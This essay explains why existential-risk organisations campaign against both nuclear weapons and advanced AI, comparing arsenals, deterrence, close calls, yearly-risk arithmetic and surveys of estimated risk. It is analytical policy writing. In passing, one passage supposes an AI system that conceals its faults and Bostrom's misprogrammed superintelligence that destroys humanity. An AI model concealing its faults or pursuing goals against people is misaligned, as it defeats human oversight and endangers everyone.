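# Why existential-risk organisations campaign on both nuclear weapons and AI

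## The organisations and the two causes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that campaigns against large-scale dangers from technology. Five people founded it in 2014, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It is best known for its open letters on artificial intelligence. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. FLI has also campaigned against nuclear weapons. In March 2017, as governments met at the United Nations to negotiate a treaty banning them, it delivered a letter of support from more than 3,000 scientists, including 28 Nobel laureates (Conn, 2017, *Hawking, Higgs and Over 3,000 Other Scientists Support UN Nuclear Ban Negotiations*).

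The Future of Life Institute (FLI) puts nuclear weapons and AI under one mission, though the two causes seem to have little in common. Governments own nuclear weapons and have had them since 1945, whereas the AI that FLI most fears does not exist yet, and the people trying to build it work mostly for private companies. FLI's *Our mission* lists nuclear war as one of its four current concerns, alongside advanced AI, military AI and "pro-social platforms", although most of its projects are now about AI.

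### Who works on what

FLI belongs to a small group of organisations that have worked on existential risk in general, meaning any risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, was an early member of the group. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011 after meeting at a conference of professional risk analysts. *GCRI 2019 Plans* lists AI and nuclear war among the institute's seven main topics. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed in 2012. Its *About us* page lists its founders as the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to start FLI two years later.

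An organisation that covers several risks need not give them equal time. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) once conceded that it and its peers do not often examine nuclear risk. It said this was because the risk has been steady for decades and an elaborate set of institutions already governs it, and because national-security secrecy keeps outsiders from much of the information they would need. CSER may now be giving nuclear risk more attention. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reports that CSER launched an open textbook and course on nuclear weapons in May 2026, and that its new director, S. M. Amadae, specialises in nuclear security. Still, CSER and GCRI mainly study risks and advise on them. FLI also runs petitions, films and advertising, which makes it the main case of cross-cause advocacy, meaning campaigning by one organisation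 on two or more separate risks.

Other organisations work only on AI. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. According to MIRI's timeline, within about three years he had concluded that aligning smarter-than-human AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to it. MIRI now argues for an international halt. (FLI's website calls FLI the "world's oldest and largest AI think tank", but MIRI is fourteen years older, so whether FLI is the oldest depends on what counts as a think tank.) The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, dates from 2022. In 2023 it organised a widely signed statement acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI. Its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* treats that statement as a forerunner of FLI's letter on superintelligence.

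The organisations born of the bomb are mostly much older:

- The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1945) is a magazine that veterans of the wartime bomb project started in Chicago. It sets the Doomsday Clock.
- The Federation of American Scientists (1945) also began with scientists who had worked on the bomb. Its analysts now produce some of the standard estimates of the world's arsenals.
- Pugwash (1957) takes its name from the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met to discuss disarmament.
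- International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, or IPPNW (1980), was the work of American and Soviet doctors.
- The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, or ICAN (2007), grew out of IPPNW and led the civil-society campaign for the ban treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017.

These categories are only approximate. An old survey by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy listed MIRI with CSER and GCRI among the groups working on global catastrophic risks "broadly", although MIRI had always focused on AI. The nuclear organisations have also begun to work on AI, sometimes with funding from FLI. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced one such project.

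### Extinction and catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills on a worldwide scale but from which humanity could recover. Recovery, rather than the death toll alone, distinguishes it from an existential catastrophe. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, but an existential one if they never did.

For nuclear weapons, most of the uncertainty is about whether a global catastrophe would also be an existential one. The worst effect in the literature is nuclear winter, a global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from cities burning after a nuclear war. *Nuclear weapons*, a problem profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, distinguishes the two outcomes, stating that a nuclear winter could kill billions and could "possibly" bring about an existential catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's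 *Open Letter from Scientists in Support of the UN Nuclear Weapons Negotiations* warned that the fires from as few as a thousand detonations might collapse the world's food system and kill most people on Earth. Some people would survive that, so the letter, read strictly, describes a global catastrophe that might or might not become an existential one.

Fears about AI also vary widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* opens with a list of concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to potential human extinction. Only some of these are existential, and a person can sign because of any one of them.

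The organisations use different terms and definitions. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the whole species, which excludes a permanent collapse with survivors. GCRI prefers "global catastrophic risk", but Baum (2015) explained that his institute concentrates on catastrophes that could cause "major permanent harm", which is close to what others call existential. Readers therefore cannot tell from an organisation's name alone how bad an outcome must be to count.

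### Nuclear weapons in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates the world's nuclear arsenals every year. According to its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), nine states had nuclear weapons in January 2026: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held about 12,187 warheads. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

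The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute the whole decline to Russia and the United States dismantling old warheads. Their estimate of the usable stockpile rose by roughly 130 in a year, partly because they reassessed Russian forces and partly because of new weapons. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even if it reached 1,000 by 2030, its stockpile would be about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States'.

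Governments justify these arsenals by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. When deterrence works, a government refrains from striking first because it believes that enough of the other side's weapons would survive to devastate it in return. When both sides can retaliate this way, the arrangement is called mutually assured destruction. The threat has to survive a first strike to be credible, so states put missiles in submarines or keep them ready to fire within minutes. Keeping missiles this ready leaves very little time to find out whether a warning is false.

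Supporters of deterrence credit it with the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945. The 2017 signatories replied that a war can start by mistake, and that "relying on never-ending luck is not a sustainable strategy". They also complained that many nuclear powers have larger arsenals than deterrence requires, and Conn cited a Pentagon report that a few hundred warheads would be enough. This argument for smaller arsenals is easier to defend than the case for a ban, and someone could accept it while rejecting the treaty.

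Both sides of the argument over deterrence can cite the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, cites the conflict as a challenge to the logic of deterrence, presumably because two nuclear arsenals did not prevent the fighting. A defender of deterrence would point to the restraint that followed.

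Whether a state launches nuclear weapons depends on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. These are the people, sensors, computers and links used to detect an attack and to order or withhold a launch. NC3 is one area where the two causes overlap directly. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many of these systems, despite the secrecy around them. Outsiders can do little more than assume what roles AI has, but Kristensen and Korda say the general assumption is that it supports tasks such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not targeting or launch authority.

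The main legal restraint on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits their spread and commits its parties to pursue disarmament. Haggag describes a central "grand bargain" in which other states will not build nuclear weapons if those that have them move towards giving them up. That bargain is weakening. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome document. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February with no successor.

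Frustration with the disarmament half of the bargain did much to drive the ban treaty, which 122 states adopted in July 2017. Pugwash's *Statement on the opening for signature of the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017) presented the ban treaty as a path to the disarmament that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already requires.

### The two hazards side by side

AI has no equivalent of a warhead count, so campaigners offer expert judgement instead. *Our work*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), includes a safety index, and in its summer 2026 edition seven specialists assess the safety practices of nine leading AI companies. Public support is easier to measure. By September 2026, more than a million people had signed a declaration that FLI organised that March, which calls for, among other things, a prohibition on superintelligence until it is proven safe. The earlier Statement on Superintelligence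 has fewer signatures, and FLI's pages give different totals. The statement's page showed 71,390 in July 2026, while FLI's *All Open Letters* lists 134,015.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology | Nine governments | Mostly private companies |
| Whether it exists already | Yes, since 1945 | General-purpose AI does; superintelligence does not |
| What outsiders can count and inspect | Missiles, launchers and fissile material, and from these an estimate of warheads | Chips and data centres in principle; a trained model is software, easy to copy and hard to see |
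| Civilian uses | Practically none for a warhead; electricity and medicine for nuclear technology | Very many, often of the same systems that cause concern |
| What campaigners ask for | A ban on the weapons, and in the end their elimination | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |

Governments hold the warheads, but private contractors do much of the work of upgrading them, so ownership is less clear-cut than the first row suggests. These contractors give nuclear campaigners a commercial target. Susi Snyder of the Dutch project Don't Bank on the Bomb, whom Conn quotes, expected a ban on the weapons to make it possible to prohibit financing them too.

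Warhead counts are also imperfect, but they are accurate enough to support an argument. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda, working from public information, thought 4,400 was closer. Their estimates differed by only about 200, even though they had very different access to secret information. Counting is getting harder, however, because Russia and the United States stopped exchanging official data when New START ended, and Britain and France no longer disclose the size of their arsenals. No treaty has produced comparable data on AI.

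If the comparison is used to argue for treating nuclear weapons and AI alike, it is probably weakest on civilian use.

The Future of Life Institute's *About us* groups AI with nuclear technology as something that could greatly improve life or bring disaster, depending on how it is managed. That is true of nuclear technology as a whole, but warheads are distinct objects, and a state can give them up while keeping its reactors and radiotherapy. FLI tries to draw a similar line in AI by welcoming "innovative AI tools" and opposing only superintelligence. This line is difficult to draw because general-purpose systems improve by degrees, and there is no agreed test for when a useful tool becomes the thing to prohibit.

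The demands also differ in kind. Nuclear campaigners ask governments to give up weapons they already have and believe they need, with no provision for getting them back. AI campaigners ask companies and governments not to build superintelligence, and they name two conditions under which the work could resume. Their request may be easier to make, since nobody yet depends on superintelligence for their security. But nuclear campaigners can point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI campaigners have to argue from a disaster that has not happened.

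## The risk reasoning that leads to both causes

Nobody has seen an existential catastrophe, so people who campaign against nuclear weapons or AI as existential risks have to reason about how likely such a disaster is and how much harm it would do. Most of that reasoning was developed in arguments about nuclear war, decades before anyone campaigned about superintelligence.

### From the bomb to superintelligence

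*A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the idea that self-improving machines might wipe out humanity to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. It tentatively credits an H. G. Wells novel from half a century later with the first discussion of extinction by atomic weapons. Scientists took up the subject only when the bomb was developed. Some of those involved in the first nuclear tests worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though they soon dismissed the idea. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race".

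The astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues modelled the effect of a nuclear war on the climate, and he came to think that human extinction was a real possibility. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) argued that the harm of extinction includes the loss of everyone who would never be born. He said that people were leaving out these future generations when they judged extinction to be only about ten times as bad as the deaths of several hundred million. He assumed that the population stayed constant, people lived for about 100 years and humanity lasted ten million years, roughly the span of a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes of about five billion people each, or 500 trillion people still to come. By this measure, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

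The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion a year later without needing the number. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he thought, see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit believed that the difference between the 99% war and extinction was very much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so as long as anyone survives, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. (This works only if the surviving 1% can rebuild, which Parfit did not discuss.)

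He thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Utilitarians would regret the loss of future people's happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of future achievements in these areas. McMahan (1986) raised the same concern in the debate over deterrence. He considered the old question of whether it is better to be "red or dead" too narrow, perhaps mainly because it ignores what a nuclear war would do to future generations.

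Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, then put nuclear war and AI on the same list. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by how probable he thought them. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear holocaust second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. The makers of a superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that led it to destroy humanity. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator.

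Bostrom meant the order of his list as a starting point for discussion, and it seems slightly at odds with his remark in the same paper that nuclear war is a mere prelude to the risks of the twenty-first century. He was not sure that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but he kept it on the list because nobody could rule that out. His other reasons were that the climatic effects were poorly understood, that future arms races might produce even larger arsenals, and that a collapse of civilisation might leave the survivors vulnerable. He did not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk.

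Bostrom set a low bar for calling something a risk. He counted igniting the atmosphere as a genuine existential risk, although physicists now know that it could not have happened, because the people who had to decide did not know that. Sagan was stricter, at least in principle, and began his article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims. Bostrom's approach lets people take superintelligence seriously before anyone can test the idea. But he ranked the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and that someone will switch it off third, above superintelligence. A reader who finds that absurd may reasonably ask for a stronger argument about AI than that the risk cannot be ruled out.

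He also complained that little systematic work existed on the subject. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical chapter from the book *Calamity Theory*, uses database searches to dispute this. One database of mostly humanities and social-science research returned 66,809 results for "human extinction" but only a little over 100 for "existential risk". Plenty of people had been writing about the subject under other names, including nuclear war.

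### The shared argument

The argument that campaigners now apply to both causes goes roughly like this:

1. An existential catastrophe cannot be undone, so the loss includes everything that people would otherwise have gone on to do.
2. People cannot learn to prevent such a catastrophe by trial and error, as they learned to make cars safer.
3. The governments and companies that create the danger gain from what they are doing and bear only a small part of the possible loss. They will therefore take more risk than is good for everyone.
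4. Technology is gaining power faster than people are improving the institutions that manage it.
5. People therefore have to act before the disaster, on their best estimate of the risk.

Most of this reasoning is in Bostrom's paper, which calls the reduction of existential risk a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay, so markets will tend to provide too little of it. The point about institutions is most associated with FLI's Max Tegmark, who describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. People invented fire, made mistakes with it, and later invented the fire extinguisher. Tegmark argues that nuclear weapons and superintelligence are too powerful for people to learn from their mistakes in this way.

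The claim about trial and error is too strong, because people can learn from smaller events. Sagan joked that nobody could test the long-term effects of nuclear war, "at least not more than once", but Washington and Moscow did set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Bostrom himself noted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, though he thought that most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. For AI, the value of such lessons depends largely on whether early failures will resemble the final one. People who expect AI to become dangerous gradually can hope to correct mistakes along the way, unlike those who expect a sudden jump in ability or a system that conceals its faults.

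The claim about incentives needs qualifying. A president who starts a nuclear war or a chief executive who loses control of a superintelligence would probably suffer along with everyone else, so both have good reason to avoid the disaster. But they also have rivals, and each may think that holding back will only give the advantage to someone less careful. Bystanders have no say in either decision. In Scientific American's *Why 3,000 Scientists Think Nuclear Arsenals Make Us Less Safe*, Tegmark wrote that the nuclear powers endanger everyone else without asking permission, and that leaders of many other countries resent it.

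Some of the danger from nuclear weapons is deliberate. Bostrom mentions that a state may gain by making its own control systems risky, because an enemy will then fear that a crisis could escalate out of control. If a government removed every chance of escalation, its threats might no longer deter anyone. This gives defenders of deterrence a reason to resist some kinds of risk reduction. AI companies have no comparable reason to want their systems to be dangerous.

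The conclusion that people should act early leaves open how far they may go. Bostrom accepted that prevention could require moral as well as economic sacrifices, and he wrote that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. A government could use this reasoning to justify a preventive war, just as a campaigner could use it to justify a treaty. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom promoted "maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who applied the rule strictly would give no weight to a nuclear war that humanity survived, unless it made a later existential catastrophe more likely.

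### How a yearly risk accumulates

A yearly risk that looks small can become a large one over a lifetime. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear war in any one year. The chance of getting through that year without a war is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same, and what happens in one year does not affect the next, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one war is therefore:

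1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance of a war is 1% a year, the chance over 75 years is about 53%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 7%. Halving the higher rate to 0.5% would lower the 75-year chance to about 31%, so even modest reductions in the annual risk are worthwhile.

The formula can also convert the probability of a war over a whole period into an annual one. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that there was a 61% chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011, or about 1.4% a year. They add that it is probably too early to say what the chances really were. Vice reported a lower figure from the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, who in 2008 put a child's chance of dying by a nuclear weapon at 10%, or about 0.14% a year over a 75-year life. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Hellman's is the chance of dying in a nuclear war rather than of one taking place, but a tenfold gap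 is still large.

Some people take the reasoning further and say that a nuclear war is bound to happen eventually, which is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if the risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth of its value each year, the total chance of a war would level off at about 18%. Governments could therefore avoid near-certain war without abolishing nuclear weapons, provided that they kept making them safer.

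A constant yearly rate is a simplification even for nuclear arsenals, since the danger in October 1962 was far above average. It is still tolerable for them because the weapons stand ready every year and false alarms keep occurring. It suits AI much less well, because a large part of the risk may lie in a single transition, when someone first builds a superintelligence. If that transition carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, to take an illustrative figure, the total risk would be 10% whether it happened in 2030 or in 2080.

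Delay therefore affects the two risks differently. Each year that governments put off disarmament adds to the accumulated risk of nuclear war, whereas a year's delay in building superintelligence adds no risk by itself and may reduce it, if people use the time to make the transition safer. FLI can therefore consistently call for rapid nuclear disarmament and a halt to building superintelligence. The contrast is only partial, since some dangers from AI, such as its use by criminals, also recur every year, and rival developers might go through the transition separately.

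### What close calls can show

The formula is only as reliable as its value for *p*, which nobody can measure directly. Campaigners therefore rely on close calls, incidents in which error, accident or crisis nearly led someone to use nuclear weapons. In his *Scientific American* article, Tegmark wrote of "a seemingly endless series of near-misses". The two best-known cases involve Soviet officers, both of whom FLI later honoured.

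On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Its captain apparently thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, opposed him, and the submarine surfaced. Beard and Bronson, who misdate the incident to 1963, write that the story remained largely unknown until 2002.

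On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had picked up nothing. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

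Such incidents continued after the Cold War. In 1995, Russian radar operators took a research rocket from Norway for a possible missile, an example given in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *New Paper*. The paper it announces, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), is by the institute's founders and a colleague. It is one of the few attempts to use false alarms to estimate the probability of such a war. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use for nuclear power stations, to work back from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. Here the disaster is that the United States or Russia launches missiles in reply to an attack that is not happening.

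The tree follows the American procedure for handling a warning, on the assumption that the Russian one is similar. If one kind of sensor, satellite or radar, picks up a possible attack, officers hold a "Missile Display Conference" to investigate. If a different kind of sensor confirms it, they move to a "Threat Assessment Conference". If they still have high confidence in the warning, they call a "Missile Attack Conference" and brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch. The president may have half an hour or effectively no time, depending on where the missiles seem to come from.

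Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive at random but at some average rate, and based that rate on American records from 1977 to 1983. Their model combines this rate with the chance that officers pass an alarm up the chain and the chance that leaders respond by launching. In the model, a warning from one kind of sensor can reach the leaders during a crisis if officers cannot resolve it in time. The model also includes the chance that someone mistakes a nuclear terrorist attack for an attack by the other country. Since nobody knows most of these numbers, Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the calculation many times with values picked at random from those ranges.

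The median estimate was a 0.9% chance of inadvertent war per year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If those rates stayed constant for 75 years, the chance of war would be about 49% at the median, 1.5% at the bottom of the range and more than 99% at the top, which is too wide a range to establish how worried people should be.

The model is probably more useful for comparing remedies. Barrett and colleagues considered keeping each country's submarines further from the other's border, which would give leaders more time to decide, and lowering alert levels part of the time. In the model, both measures reduced the risk of inadvertent war. Barrett and colleagues did not recommend them, because someone would first have to check whether they made a deliberate attack more likely.

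Baum, De Neufville and Barrett gave no probability in a follow-up paper, *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (2018), on the grounds that it would take more detailed analysis than one paper could provide. Governments do not seem to do much better. RAND, an American research organisation, found no method that the United States consistently used to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists criticised most risk assessment in arms control for relying on intuition and experience, which can give very different answers. In an example from Bostrom's paper, President Kennedy is said to have once put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, while John von Neumann, who helped to design early American nuclear strategy, reportedly considered war certain.

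A defender of deterrence can instead read the record of close calls as evidence that the safeguards work, since there have been many false alarms and no mistaken launches. Suppose there had been 30 serious false alarms in 60 years, none of which led to a launch. This record would be almost certain if each alarm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a launch, but it would still occur about one time in five if the chance were 1 in 20. Those chances imply yearly risks of about 0.05% and 2.5% respectively. A clean record therefore rules out extremely fragile systems, but not ones that are fragile enough to worry about.

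Asking what stopped each incident is more useful. If officers dismiss a warning at the first conference because the other sensors show nothing, the system has worked as its designers intended. Petrov's case is closer to this than campaigners usually suggest. His job was to check what the computers reported, and even if he had passed the alarm on, his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. Arkhipov's case is more troubling because the submarine was out of contact, so nobody above him could have stepped in, and he might easily have been on a different vessel. However, the best-known account of what the captain intended comes from a crew member's recollections decades later.

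Secrecy makes the record even harder to interpret, since the B-59 story took forty years to come out and there may be others like it. The method hardly works for superintelligence. An AI system that misbehaves today may be a warning, but nobody can draw the fault tree because nobody knows what else would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe.

### Future people and living people

Many people will not accept the weight that Sagan and Parfit gave to future generations. If humanity died out, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so it is hard to say who would have suffered the loss. Sagan's figures also lead to trade-offs that few people would make. If extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills 500 million people, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as preventing that war for certain.

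Parfit knew that counting possible people creates a problem. If adding lives worth living always makes the world better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one in which everyone lives very well. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided it and solved the related problems. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, discussed a broader theme of the book, Parfit's view that our reasons for acting "should become more impersonal". Someone who thinks morality is mainly about what we owe to one another has grounds to resist that view, and with it the idea that 500 trillion possible people outweigh everyone alive. Parfit's point about science and art does not depend on adding up lives, but it will persuade only those who think such achievements matter more than the people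 who enjoy them.

The usual reply is that the case for working on either cause doesn't depend on counting future people. Sagan cited estimates that a major nuclear war would immediately kill between several hundred million and 1.1 billion people. If a war that killed 500 million had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be 500,000 deaths a year. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths. Anyone who accepts probabilities of roughly this size has enough reason to act, but they are only illustrative, and someone who thinks the risk from AI is far below 1% will not find the second figure persuasive.

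This reply is a good defence of working on both risks, but it changes how they compare. If only living people count, a war that kills 99% of them is almost as bad as extinction, so it matters much less whether anyone would survive. If future people also count, as Parfit suggested, a nuclear war that humanity could recover from matters far less than an unrecoverable AI catastrophe. Parfit was writing about nuclear war, but his comparison can now lead people to work on AI and leave nuclear weapons to others.

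Counting only the living also strengthens the case against a long halt to AI. Superintelligence might produce cures for diseases that are killing people now, and some of those people would die before a delayed cure arrived. Their deaths would be a very small loss compared with trillions of future lives, but a serious one if the aim is to protect people alive today.

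## How large the two risks are thought to be

People who agree that existential risks should come first can still rank nuclear weapons and AI very differently. For nuclear weapons, the ranking depends on both the chance of a war and the chance that a war would end in extinction. Most people who have tried to estimate these chances think that a nuclear war this century is a serious possibility and that extinction from one is very unlikely. Someone who looks mainly at the chance of war will consider nuclear weapons an emergency, while multiplying the two chances may lead someone else to judge the risk a hundred times smaller than the one from AI.

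### The chance of a nuclear war

*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023), a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, combines published estimates and puts the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year. Ruhl also cites the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, whose average was 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. He considers all such estimates, including his own, badly flawed and thinks a range gives a fuller picture. He quotes Martin Hellman's range of 0.1% to 10% a year. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of some kind of nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50%.

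The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected the reasons behind such disagreements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated various risks and tried to change one another's minds. They disagreed even about how often nuclear catastrophes had happened in the past. Most put the rate at zero, because FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years. Some of them then excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which returned the count to zero. One team noted that these choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

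An event that has never happened may still be possible. Some forecasters estimated the risk with a statistical shortcut. Under the "rule of three", if something has not happened in *n* years, one can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/*n*. For 77 years, that gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, which rules out very little.

### The chance of extinction

The best-known pair of estimates is probably from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI. 80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear war lower, at about 1 in 10,000. In the tournament, FRI asked only about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

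Several surveys have covered only AI. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential threat.

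*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports much higher estimates from 89 people who attended a Harvard event that March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. The question assumed that nobody would impede AI development, and the respondents were not a representative sample, since they had chosen to attend an event about that book.

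| Source and date | Who answered | Question | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 10% (historical) |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% (historical) |
| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists in each risk | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% (historical) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | not asked | 5% (historical) |
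| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | The charity's own judgement | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.01% | not in its nuclear profile |
| Harvard event, 2026 | 89 members of the audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | not asked | 50% before, 70% after |

The older AI figures are useful mainly as a record of what people thought at the time. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants could not consider later developments in AI. The nuclear figures are less outdated, although they also predate the end of New START.

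The nuclear figures do not all measure the same thing either. 80,000 Hours gives a lower probability for existential catastrophe than the superforecasters gave for extinction alone, even though existential catastrophe includes extinction and so should be at least as likely. It explains that most published estimates seem to exaggerate nuclear winter.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the tournament's estimates. Only 13 nuclear specialists answered the extinction question. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 10 of 161 forecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction at exactly zero, and 7 of 163 did the same for AI, although zero is hard to defend for anything physically possible.

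The wording of the question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed the public separately, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A reader pointed this out in a comment on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and an FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee guessed that the effect was smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody seems to have checked this.

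Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. The two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their record so far gives little reason to prefer either. Even if one group had clearly done better on two-year questions, it would not necessarily be better at judging the chance of extinction by 2100.

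The tournament still shows most clearly why nuclear weapons and AI can change places in a ranking of risks, because the same people estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction separately.

| Median estimates by 2100, from 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies | Extinction | Implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
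| Nuclear, specialists | 8% | 0.55% | about 1 in 15 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| AI, specialists | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

The last column is rough, since dividing one median by another does not give the median person's view. But the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, and AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, so they could reasonably have put either cause first.

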